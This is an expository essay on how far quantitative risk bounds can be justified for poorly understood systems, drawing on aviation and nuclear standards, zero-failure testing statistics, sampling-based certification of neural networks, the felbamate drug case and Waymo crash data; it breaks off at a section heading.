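# Quantitative Risk Bounds for Poorly Understood Systems, and the Principle of Not Ruling Out Unknown Risks

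## What is a quantitative risk bound, and what must be known to state one?

A quantitative risk bound is a claim that the probability of a stated harm, over a stated use and period, is at most a given number. Aircraft makers argue for such bounds when they seek certification for a new airliner, and nuclear plant operators do much the same when they defend a reactor's safety. Governments and companies are now debating whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, needs similar bounds. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

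Engineers design an aircraft part by part and can explain what each part is for. AI is a harder case because training a model on data produces billions of numerical settings that nobody chose individually. To judge whether a bound on the risk of such a system is justified, we need to define "risk" and then examine the evidence for the bound.

### Three questions

Specialists have struggled to define risk. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that a committee of the Society for Risk Analysis worked on a definition for four years, gave up, and advised each author to supply their own. Many engineers use the definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Kaplan and Garrick write the answers as triplets (s, p,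 x), each giving a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets.

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" because multiplication hides the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent mishap. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both give an expected toll of one death, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. A risk bound gives only an upper limit on the probability of damage at or above one chosen level, such as 100 deaths.

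The definition applies fairly easily to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of their outcomes. It is harder to fill in the triplets for AI systems.

### Estimates, bounds and thresholds

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. A frequency is how often something would happen if people repeated the same activity many times, while a probability is a degree of confidence, given the evidence. Nobody knows the true frequency of a rare accident, so an analyst draws a probability curve over its possible values.

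An estimate is a central value of that curve, the analyst's best guess. An upper bound at 90% confidence is a higher value, which the analyst is 90% sure the true frequency does not exceed. The confidence level is part of the claim, since the same evidence gives a higher bound at 99% than at 90%.

One can have a bound on a risk without a useful estimate of it. Kaplan gives the example of a toxicologist who feeds a low dose of a substance to 100 mice, none of which falls ill. If the dose sickened one mouse in ten, the chance of this result would be 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000, so the toxicologist can safely dismiss that rate. But a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the same result about 90% of the time, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 about 99% of the time. The experiment therefore puts an upper bound on the rate but gives almost no guide to how far below that bound the rate lies.

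A risk threshold, by contrast, expresses a decision about the level of estimated risk above which an activity counts as unacceptable. No amount of data about a machine will settle where that level should be. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people accept a risk, if at all, for the benefits that come with it and because they have no safer way to get them.

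A regulator's verdict can depend on whether it compares the threshold with an estimate of the risk or with an upper bound on it. Suppose an analyst's best estimate for some accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the 95% upper bound is 1 in 5,000. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the applicant passes on the estimate but fails on the bound. Neither practice is wrong, but ignorance counts against the applicant mainly when the regulator uses the bound.

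AI companies have mostly worked with capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues offer a template for an AI risk threshold, in which the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Because abilities are easier to test than risks, they recommend that companies rely on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found general agreement among 166 experts that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking.

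Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is only one input to a risk calculation, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, against which target and by what route. A company can therefore show that its model is below a capability threshold without having bounded the probability of harm.

### The numbers in use

The best-known risk bound in engineering comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large airliners. The manufacturer has to show that each "catastrophic failure condition" has an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. Such a condition is a failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The FAA interprets "on the order of" as allowing up to a factor of three, and it generally does not accept a calculation alone as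 proof.

The British nuclear figures concern risks to people, not machines. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for a member of the public. For a worker the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both. ONR applies the 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million levels to any individual's yearly risk of death from radiation accidents. For accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more, it uses stricter levels of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Its inspectors compare these levels with best estimates of risk rather than upper bounds, and use them as a guide to where to focus.

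The British framework is still changing. ONR (2026) took comments on the draft until 18 September, planned to publish the final text by the end of the year, and intends to update the risk framework again after a government panel reports on what nuclear risk is tolerable.

Comparing the aviation and nuclear figures requires converting their units. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the standard has about 3 chances in a million a year of suffering any one catastrophic failure condition. If it has 100 such conditions, its total risk is about 3 in 10,000 a year. The British figures are risks to a person, so the comparison would also require working out how much of each year any one passenger spends on board.

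The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim was fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all aircraft systems together, on the assumption that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing 1 in 10 million by 100 gives each failure condition a share of 1 in a billion, the famous figure. The shares add up to the total only if the list of failure conditions is complete.

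### The risk that is not on the list

Write R for the total probability of the harm in the stated period. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ be the probabilities that each listed failure mode (a particular way in which the system can go wrong) brings the harm about, and let u be the probability that some unlisted failure mode does so. Then

R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) + u

The equation is exact if the failure modes do not overlap. If they do, the right-hand side is somewhat too high, but it still gives a valid upper bound.

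Suppose an analyst proves that the bracket is at most B. Then R is at most B + u. Nothing in the calculation limits u, so B bounds only the listed part. If every listed probability is accurate, the bracket is a lower limit on the total. In the aviation example, one hundred conditions at 1 in a billion per hour each add up to 1 in 10 million. If unlisted failures contributed 1 in a million, the true total would be eleven times the calculated one, and halving every listed risk would lower the total by less than 5%.

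Critics raised this objection in the 1970s against the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's calculation of accident risks at nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase the critic as worried about the scenarios missing from the list, "those you haven't thought of". They conceded the point and added a category called "other" to the set of triplets, which is the origin of the term u. They argued that the analyst should then assign "other" a probability, as with anything else, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The analyst always has at least one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the "other" category has happened yet, because any that had would already be on the list.

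A record of 1,000 reactor-years without an unlisted kind of accident is strong evidence that such accidents are not very frequent. If they struck each reactor once in 100 years on average, the chance of a record this clean would be about 1 in 20,000. But the chance would be 90% at once in 10,000 years and 99.9% at once in a million years, so the record hardly distinguishes between these two rates, which are the ones that matter to ONR. In that range, the estimate depends almost entirely on what the analyst believed beforehand.

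The clean record can also mislead, because analysts add each surprise to the list after it happens, which returns the count for "other" to zero. An industry could suffer a new kind of accident every decade and still report that no unlisted kind had ever occurred. The rate at which past accidents surprised analysts would be a better guide.

Kaplan and Garrick also replied that incompleteness is no argument against reactors in particular, since any alternative has unlisted risks too. That is true, but the unlisted risks need not be equally large. People have usually had more time to discover and list the risks of an old technology than those of a new one.

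### Chance and ignorance

Some uncertainty would remain even with complete knowledge. A person who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If a person does not know whether a coin is bent, more tosses will reduce that uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty enters a risk calculation in several places. An engineer assessing a pair of safety valves may be unsure how often one sticks, which is parameter uncertainty. Model uncertainty is doubt about the calculation's assumptions, such as treating the valves as failing independently when a single cold night could freeze both. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysis has left out failure modes, such as a technician closing both valves for maintenance. ONR expects operators to make cautious assumptions to compensate for uncertainty about material properties,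 analytical methods and the definition of hazards, which roughly correspond to these three types.

The probability curves that Kaplan and Garrick recommend deal well with parameter uncertainty. The analyst replaces the valve's single failure rate with a range of rates and carries that range through to the result. The resulting "90% confident" bound still assumes that the model is right and the list is complete, unless the analyst has made a separate allowance for both. Readers of a risk study can easily mistake the width of the published band for all of the uncertainty.

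A large share of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of historical data, gaps in risk analysis, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and training that produces hard-to-interpret systems.

### What there is to understand

People may call a system "poorly understood" because they do not know its behaviour, its internal mechanism, or its failure modes. Its behaviour is what it does across its operating conditions, meaning the range and frequency of situations it meets in real use. Its internal mechanism is the process that produces this behaviour. Knowing one of the three does not guarantee knowing the others.

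Engineers know how modern aircraft electronics work, because people wrote the software and specified the connections, but they may still miss some of the ways these systems can fail. According to the FAA, an advisory working group warned in 1998 that the usual methods of analysis might not adequately cover highly integrated systems with complex, interrelated functions. The troublesome faults include mistakes in the requirements and unforeseen interactions between systems, which can make the aircraft behave in ways no designer intended even when every component works as specified.

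A large language model is nearly the reverse case. Users know that chatbots sometimes invent facts, and a tester can ask one 10,000 questions and count the invented facts without tracing how the network produced any of them. Testers can observe this failure mode and much of the model's behaviour, but the mechanism is mostly hidden. Touzet and colleagues quote a comparison with web search engines, whose developers can explain what each component does and investigate why a particular result appeared. Developers of general-purpose AI models have only a minimal ability to do the same. Touzet and colleagues add that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere.

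A bound based on counted trials requires knowing that the trials resemble the operating conditions, but not how the system works. A bound based on adding up failure modes requires a list of the modes, a probability for each, and an upper limit on u. Knowing how the system works helps with both, since it can give reasons to believe that untested conditions will resemble tested ones or that a whole class of failures cannot occur.

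In Kaplan's mouse example, the toxicologist can rule out a sickness rate of one in ten with no idea how the substance acts on the body. So the claim that a quantitative bound is only as useful as the understanding behind it is false if it means that nobody can bound the risk of a system whose internal mechanism is unknown. The claim is harder to dismiss on a looser reading, because the bound from 100 mice is weak and holds only for that dose and that kind of mouse. To extend it to a smaller risk or a different animal, the toxicologist needs either far more data or some knowledge of the biology.

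A companion claim is that an unknown risk, a possible harm whose cause or pathway nobody has yet identified, must not be set to zero. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox by some people. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have answered "Of course not". An analyst who leaves u out of the sum makes the same mistake, because omitting a term is equivalent to setting it to zero. But refusing to set u to zero does not determine its value. It could still be one in a billion or one in ten, and without an upper limit on u there is no bound on R.

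## How small a risk can testing alone demonstrate?

An analyst can put an upper bound on u without knowing what it contains by running the whole system and counting its failures. A failure counts whether or not anyone had listed its cause, so the count is direct evidence about the total risk R. The difficulty is that demonstrating a smaller risk takes more trials.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the odds for the next. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

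(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

All 100 of Kaplan's mice stayed healthy, so we can be 95% confident that the sickness rate is below about 3%. In general, if n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. If one trial fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

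The 95% here means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

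For a machine that runs continuously, the tester counts hours instead of trials.

| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

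The last row is the FAA's figure for a catastrophic failure condition. Testing alone can demonstrate the risk levels in the first two rows, and a company with a large fleet might be able to demonstrate the third.

### Why testing cannot certify ultra-reliable software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with a single copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and such equipment is usually too expensive to test more than ten.

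Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten the testing. One candidate was a "reliability growth model", which projects how the failure rate will keep falling if programmers find a fault, fix it and test again, as they normally do. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the aviation target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

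Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check ten a second, 16 days of testing cover more than a million years of use. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so the same tester would save no time.

Redundancy does not much reduce the testing needed, because a tester would have to watch for joint failures about as long as for the failures of a single ultra-reliable program to prove that they are rare enough. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the system uses the majority answer, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about 3 times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about 1 chance in 100 million per hour. Without independence,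 the hourly figure could be anything up to about 1 in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem. Imagine an observer who starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer weights each rate λ by e^(−λt₀), the chance that it would have produced the clean run. Averaging the prospects of survival over those weights gives

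P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a million hours.

An observer with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer must believe before the test that the program has a 46% chance of lasting that long, and the test raises this to 50%.

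A development method's track record can give only limited support for such a belief. Suppose all n of the method's products so far have met their reliability targets. If we initially considered every success rate equally likely, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

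According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommend statistical testing for software in the top safety class, but recognise that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The smallest risk that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, so no fixed limit applies to all systems. Some later writers credited the 1993 paper with a ceiling of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had proposed no such number. Cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests feasible.

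### How much prior evidence helps

A Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior, meaning a weight for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify all of these weights, and when a test produces few failures or none, the unjustified ones can determine the answer. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design target. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with that statement.

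Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design target g, and let p be the less demanding limit to demonstrate. After n trials without failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ at g and the rest just above p. The assessor's confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. US drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car matches that rate takes 275 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, the requirement drops to 69 million miles. With 10% initial confidence, it rises to 476 million. An assessor who is 90% confident holds odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%, so the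 test only has to roughly double the odds.

Prior confidence in a system reduces the testing needed, but only modestly compared with the gap in aviation between the testing needed and the testing that is feasible. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system meets a design target of one failure in 100 billion hours. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in a billion hours would still take about 750 million hours without a failure, or 86,000 years with one unit. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the design target, because the assessor has given no grounds for thinking one rate below the target more likely than another.

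A failure during the test means that much more testing is needed. For a limit of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, a single fatality raises the conservative requirement to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% initial confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely at the start would require 1.15 billion miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. Some of the saving in test miles would then come from understanding part of the car.

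Another way to spread the burden is to deploy gradually. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a company keeps early deployment small and uses each period of safe operation to support predictions about the next. The public bears some risk while the evidence builds up, but keeping early deployment small limits that risk.

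### A proposal to certify neural networks by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate for neural networks in *Bounding the Black Box* that requires no access to the networks' internals. In the first stage, a regulator publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. They compare this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in exchange for mobility.

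In the second stage, the developer samples the network's behaviour with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA measures how well the network copes with small random disturbances to one input, such as a scratch on a camera lens. It works as follows:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the input, keeping each change within the agreed size.
2. Run every copy through the network and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong answer.
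3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation that often makes them normal and test again. If the second test fails, stop without a result.
4. Use the mean and spread of the scores to calculate the chance that a new copy would push a wrong answer above a set confidence threshold.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) gives an example in which the wrong-answer scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so the chance of failure is about 4%.

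gRoMA repeats the process for a sample of inputs from one category, such as pictures of aeroplanes, and averages the results. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checks RoMA's accuracy against Exact Count, a formal verification method that divides up the whole input space and calculates the exact share of failures. The comparison used aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for both methods. RoMA's error was at most 1%. It took under 16 minutes on some cases that Exact Count could not finish in 24 hours.

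Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The regulator allows one failure in a billion operating hours and divides this allowance among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The developer takes correctly recognised images, adds each kind of disturbance, and runs gRoMA. The system passes if the upper limit on its failure rate is within the allowance. The example is a proof of concept and includes no measurements from a real braking system.

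### Can the tools reach one in a billion?

The accuracy check cannot show whether the tool is reliable for risks as small as one in a billion, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than that. A tool that reported "no failures" for every network with a true failure rate below 1% would have done equally well on the check.

Hoeffding's inequality makes the problem worse. Levy and Perl recommend it for working out in advance how many samples a developer needs to certify a rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence. For results between 0 and 1 and a margin of one in a billion, the calculation is

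n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At 1,000 samples a second, collecting enough for Hoeffding's inequality would take 73 million years. A zero-failure test needs 4.6 × 10⁹ samples, which would take 53 days at the same speed. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover averages near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so halving the margin quadruples the required sample, whereas halving the claimed failure rate in a zero-failure test only doubles it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon safe models. At this margin, no developer could collect enough samples to certify any model with it.

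*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) had a much easier target, because it accepted an error of up to five percentage points. It sampled 100 images in each of ten categories and reported robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%, with at most a 0.16% chance of exceeding that error. The calculation used Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that the scores can never cross, but the paper set those limits at five standard deviations either side of the average, assuming a normal distribution. The only certain limits are 0 and 1, and with those the inequality guarantees only that the chance of overstating robustness by more than five points is below 61%.

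The scores also leave out ordinary mistakes, because gRoMA tests only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. This network had an accuracy of 93.7%, so a robustness score of 99.9% excludes the 6.3% of images it got wrong without any disturbance. Likewise, if a braking system missed a pedestrian in perfect conditions, that failure would not lower its robustness score.

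RoMA depends heavily on scores being normally distributed. Levy and Katz tested 10,000 images, and the scores were normal for fewer than 13% of them before transformation. Even with the transformation, RoMA gave a result in only 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the experiment. Levy and Perl report that when text contains random typing errors, the scores often fail the normality test, which removes the formal guarantee. The estimates can still be close. In two exhaustive checks, RoMA gave 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

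Those checks involved failure rates of around 6%, where the sample contains plenty of relevant cases. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies a little over three. RoMA has to extrapolate beyond its sample, as does any method that infers rare failures of language models from more common behaviour. Suppose the scores follow a perfect bell curve except that one disturbance in a million completely confuses the network. A sample of 1,000 would miss that disturbance 99.9% of the time. The scores would then pass the normality test, and RoMA could report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate was 1,000 times higher. Levy and Perl warn that the sample could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, leading to false certification.

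Levy and Katz adopted the bell curve because they considered direct counting infeasible for very rare failures. But in their main experiment, the average chance of failure ranged from 0.6% to 2.9% across categories. They had already generated about 10 million altered images, so counting the failures would have measured those averages well without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

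The braking example also mixes up units, because its limit is per hour while RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. At ten images a second, the system handles 36,000 an hour. If a single misread image could cause a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 1 in 36 trillion, and a zero-failure test at 99% confidence would need some 166 trillion images. Weighting the disturbances by how often they occur gives an average per image, which still has to be converted to an hourly rate. A real system may ignore one bad image, but errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together. An engineer can't convert the rate properly without knowing how the system combines images before it brakes.

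Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and that a regulator who chooses that range badly will certify the wrong thing. In the braking example, the list of failure modes contains only the three disturbances, so a pedestrian half hidden behind a van falls under u.

Their first stage does not depend on these tools. A regulator could publish a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 inputs and require developers to show with 99% confidence that they meet it, which would take about 4,600 representative inputs with no failures. That would be a modest claim, but a developer could demonstrate it in an afternoon if someone could check the answers quickly enough.

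### What every count takes for granted

A bound from sampling holds only if the trials are independent, the operating conditions and the system stay the same, and the tester notices any failures. A record without failures does not show that any of these assumptions is true.

The independence assumption fails easily. Ten nearly identical images that a car records of the same empty road provide little more evidence than one. If 1,000 trials consist of 100 such groups, the limit is closer to 3% than to the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. Salako and Muhammad say that successive decisions by a car's safety monitor are approximately independent at best. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this dependence in conservative Bayesian inference by adding an unknown probability that a run will fail if the previous one did.

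A bound from testing applies to the mix of operating conditions in the test. Suppose night driving makes up 1% of test miles but 30% of miles in use. Night-time failures could then contribute 30 times as much to the overall failure rate in use as in the test. If nobody tested at night, the data put no limit on that contribution.

Developers update some software every few weeks, and each update can weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles a car would need after an update if it had already completed its 69 million. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version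 did. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

Noticing failures has become a bigger problem as simulation has made long tests easier to run. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo's self-driving cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation. Ten billion miles is more than enough for the zero-failure rule, but Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that long simulated tests shift the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the person or program that judges whether each output is correct.

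That judgement can be hard even on a real road. If a car brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Investigators have to work out what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on a model of how other road users would have behaved. Records may also omit the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that did not distinguish needless braking from failure to brake, and found that even a deliberately cautious reading could dangerously overstate a car's safety. Unrecorded failures have a simpler effect. If a tester notices only one failure in ten, the limit after a run with no observed failures is about 30/n instead of 3/n.

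## When can a bound hold although the mechanism is unknown?

Black-box evidence, which comes only from a system's inputs and outputs, can support a risk bound because counting outcomes does not require knowing the internal mechanism. Drug regulators have acted on such evidence for decades.

### A drug that nobody could explain

A company can win approval for a drug without explaining how it works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for safety and some efficacy, and that the mechanism of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered trials in the 1980s, is still unclear. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counted 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms among 583 FDA approvals from 2013 to 2023.

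Trials can measure a drug's effect even when its mechanism is unknown. Felbamate, an epilepsy drug sold as Felbatol, is a well-documented example. According to its label in the DrugCentral database, it is not known how the drug prevents seizures. In one trial, 40% of patients on felbamate worsened enough to meet the criteria for leaving the trial, against 78% of those on a low dose of an older drug. The FDA approved felbamate in 1993.

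A year after approving felbamate (Felbatol), the FDA urged most patients to stop taking it. The FDA's *Suspension of Felbatol Use Urged* (1994) linked the drug to 10 cases of aplastic anaemia, an often fatal failure of the bone marrow. Cases were appearing at about 50 times the expected rate, yet none had occurred among the roughly 1,000 patients who took the drug before approval.

No case of aplastic anemia appeared among 1,000 felbamate patients, so the zero-failure rule puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3 in 1,000. Boston University's *Evaluation of Case Reports of Aplastic Anemia in Felbamate Users*, which a division of the manufacturer funded, later confirmed 23 cases and gave a most probable rate of 127 per million users a year, within a range of 27 to 209. The bound therefore held, at more than 20 times the most probable rate. At that rate, even if all 1,000 patients had taken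 the drug for a full year, there was an 88% chance that none would develop the condition. Ruling out a rate of 127 per million would have taken about 24,000 patients without a case.

Aplastic anaemia was an unlisted failure mode, part of u, but the trials still bounded it because doctors would have noticed a patient's bone marrow failing whatever the cause. Reading "no cases" as "no risk" would be a mistake. About 110,000 people had taken felbamate by the time of the warning (Cereghino, 2003, *What Ever Happened to Felbatol?*). A limit of 3 in 1,000 allowed for up to 330 cases of aplastic anaemia among them. Doctors eventually reported 34, along with 18 cases of liver failure.

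Cereghino gives a higher number of patients before launch, about 3,300, but only some 900 of them took the drug for six months or more. Duration matters because half the cases of anaemia took 145 days or longer to appear, and the FDA knew of none that appeared in the first two and a half months of treatment. Felbamate had at least one 28-day trial, which could not have revealed the problem however many patients it enrolled. The 900 long-term patients support about the same limit as the FDA's 1,000.

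### 271 million miles without a driver

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether a developer could test a driverless car well enough before its public release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million death-free miles required to show that the cars match the US death rate. To show that they are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take five centuries, because the cars would still have fatal crashes and the tester would have to tell two similar rates apart. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Since real cars do crash, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety for either deaths or injuries.

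Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. By June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of it, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
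| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts with the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events. They account only for chance variation in those counts and treat the human rates as known. The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo leaves out any crash for which it has not yet obtained a police report, and one or two missing reports would change that row noticeably.

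The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers, with extra weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% below those of drivers in general and 90% below those of people driving recent models, a harder comparison.

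Waymo pools data from every version of its software, so its figures describe an average of past versions rather than the current one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a comparison at 7.1 million miles had already found an 80% reduction in injury crashes, which is some reassurance that years of updates have not made the cars noticeably less safe. The figures do not cover snow, or freeways, which Waymo excludes because it has driven too few miles on them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

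Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper limit on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. A single death would raise the limit to about 1.7. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

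We can infer a fall in deaths from the fall in serious injuries only if driverless cars produce deaths and injuries in about the same proportion as human drivers do. A rare fault that appears only at high speed would change that proportion. Waymo's main argument on deaths relies on its engineers' knowledge that the car does not speed, drink or get distracted. In simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers cause, but not about any new kinds that software might cause.

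Nobody had the figures in the table before Waymo began carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock were right that a developer could not collect this kind of evidence in advance, and Waymo used other arguments to justify starting. The public could tolerate the wait for data because a single car's failure harms few people.

### Collisions that nature has already run

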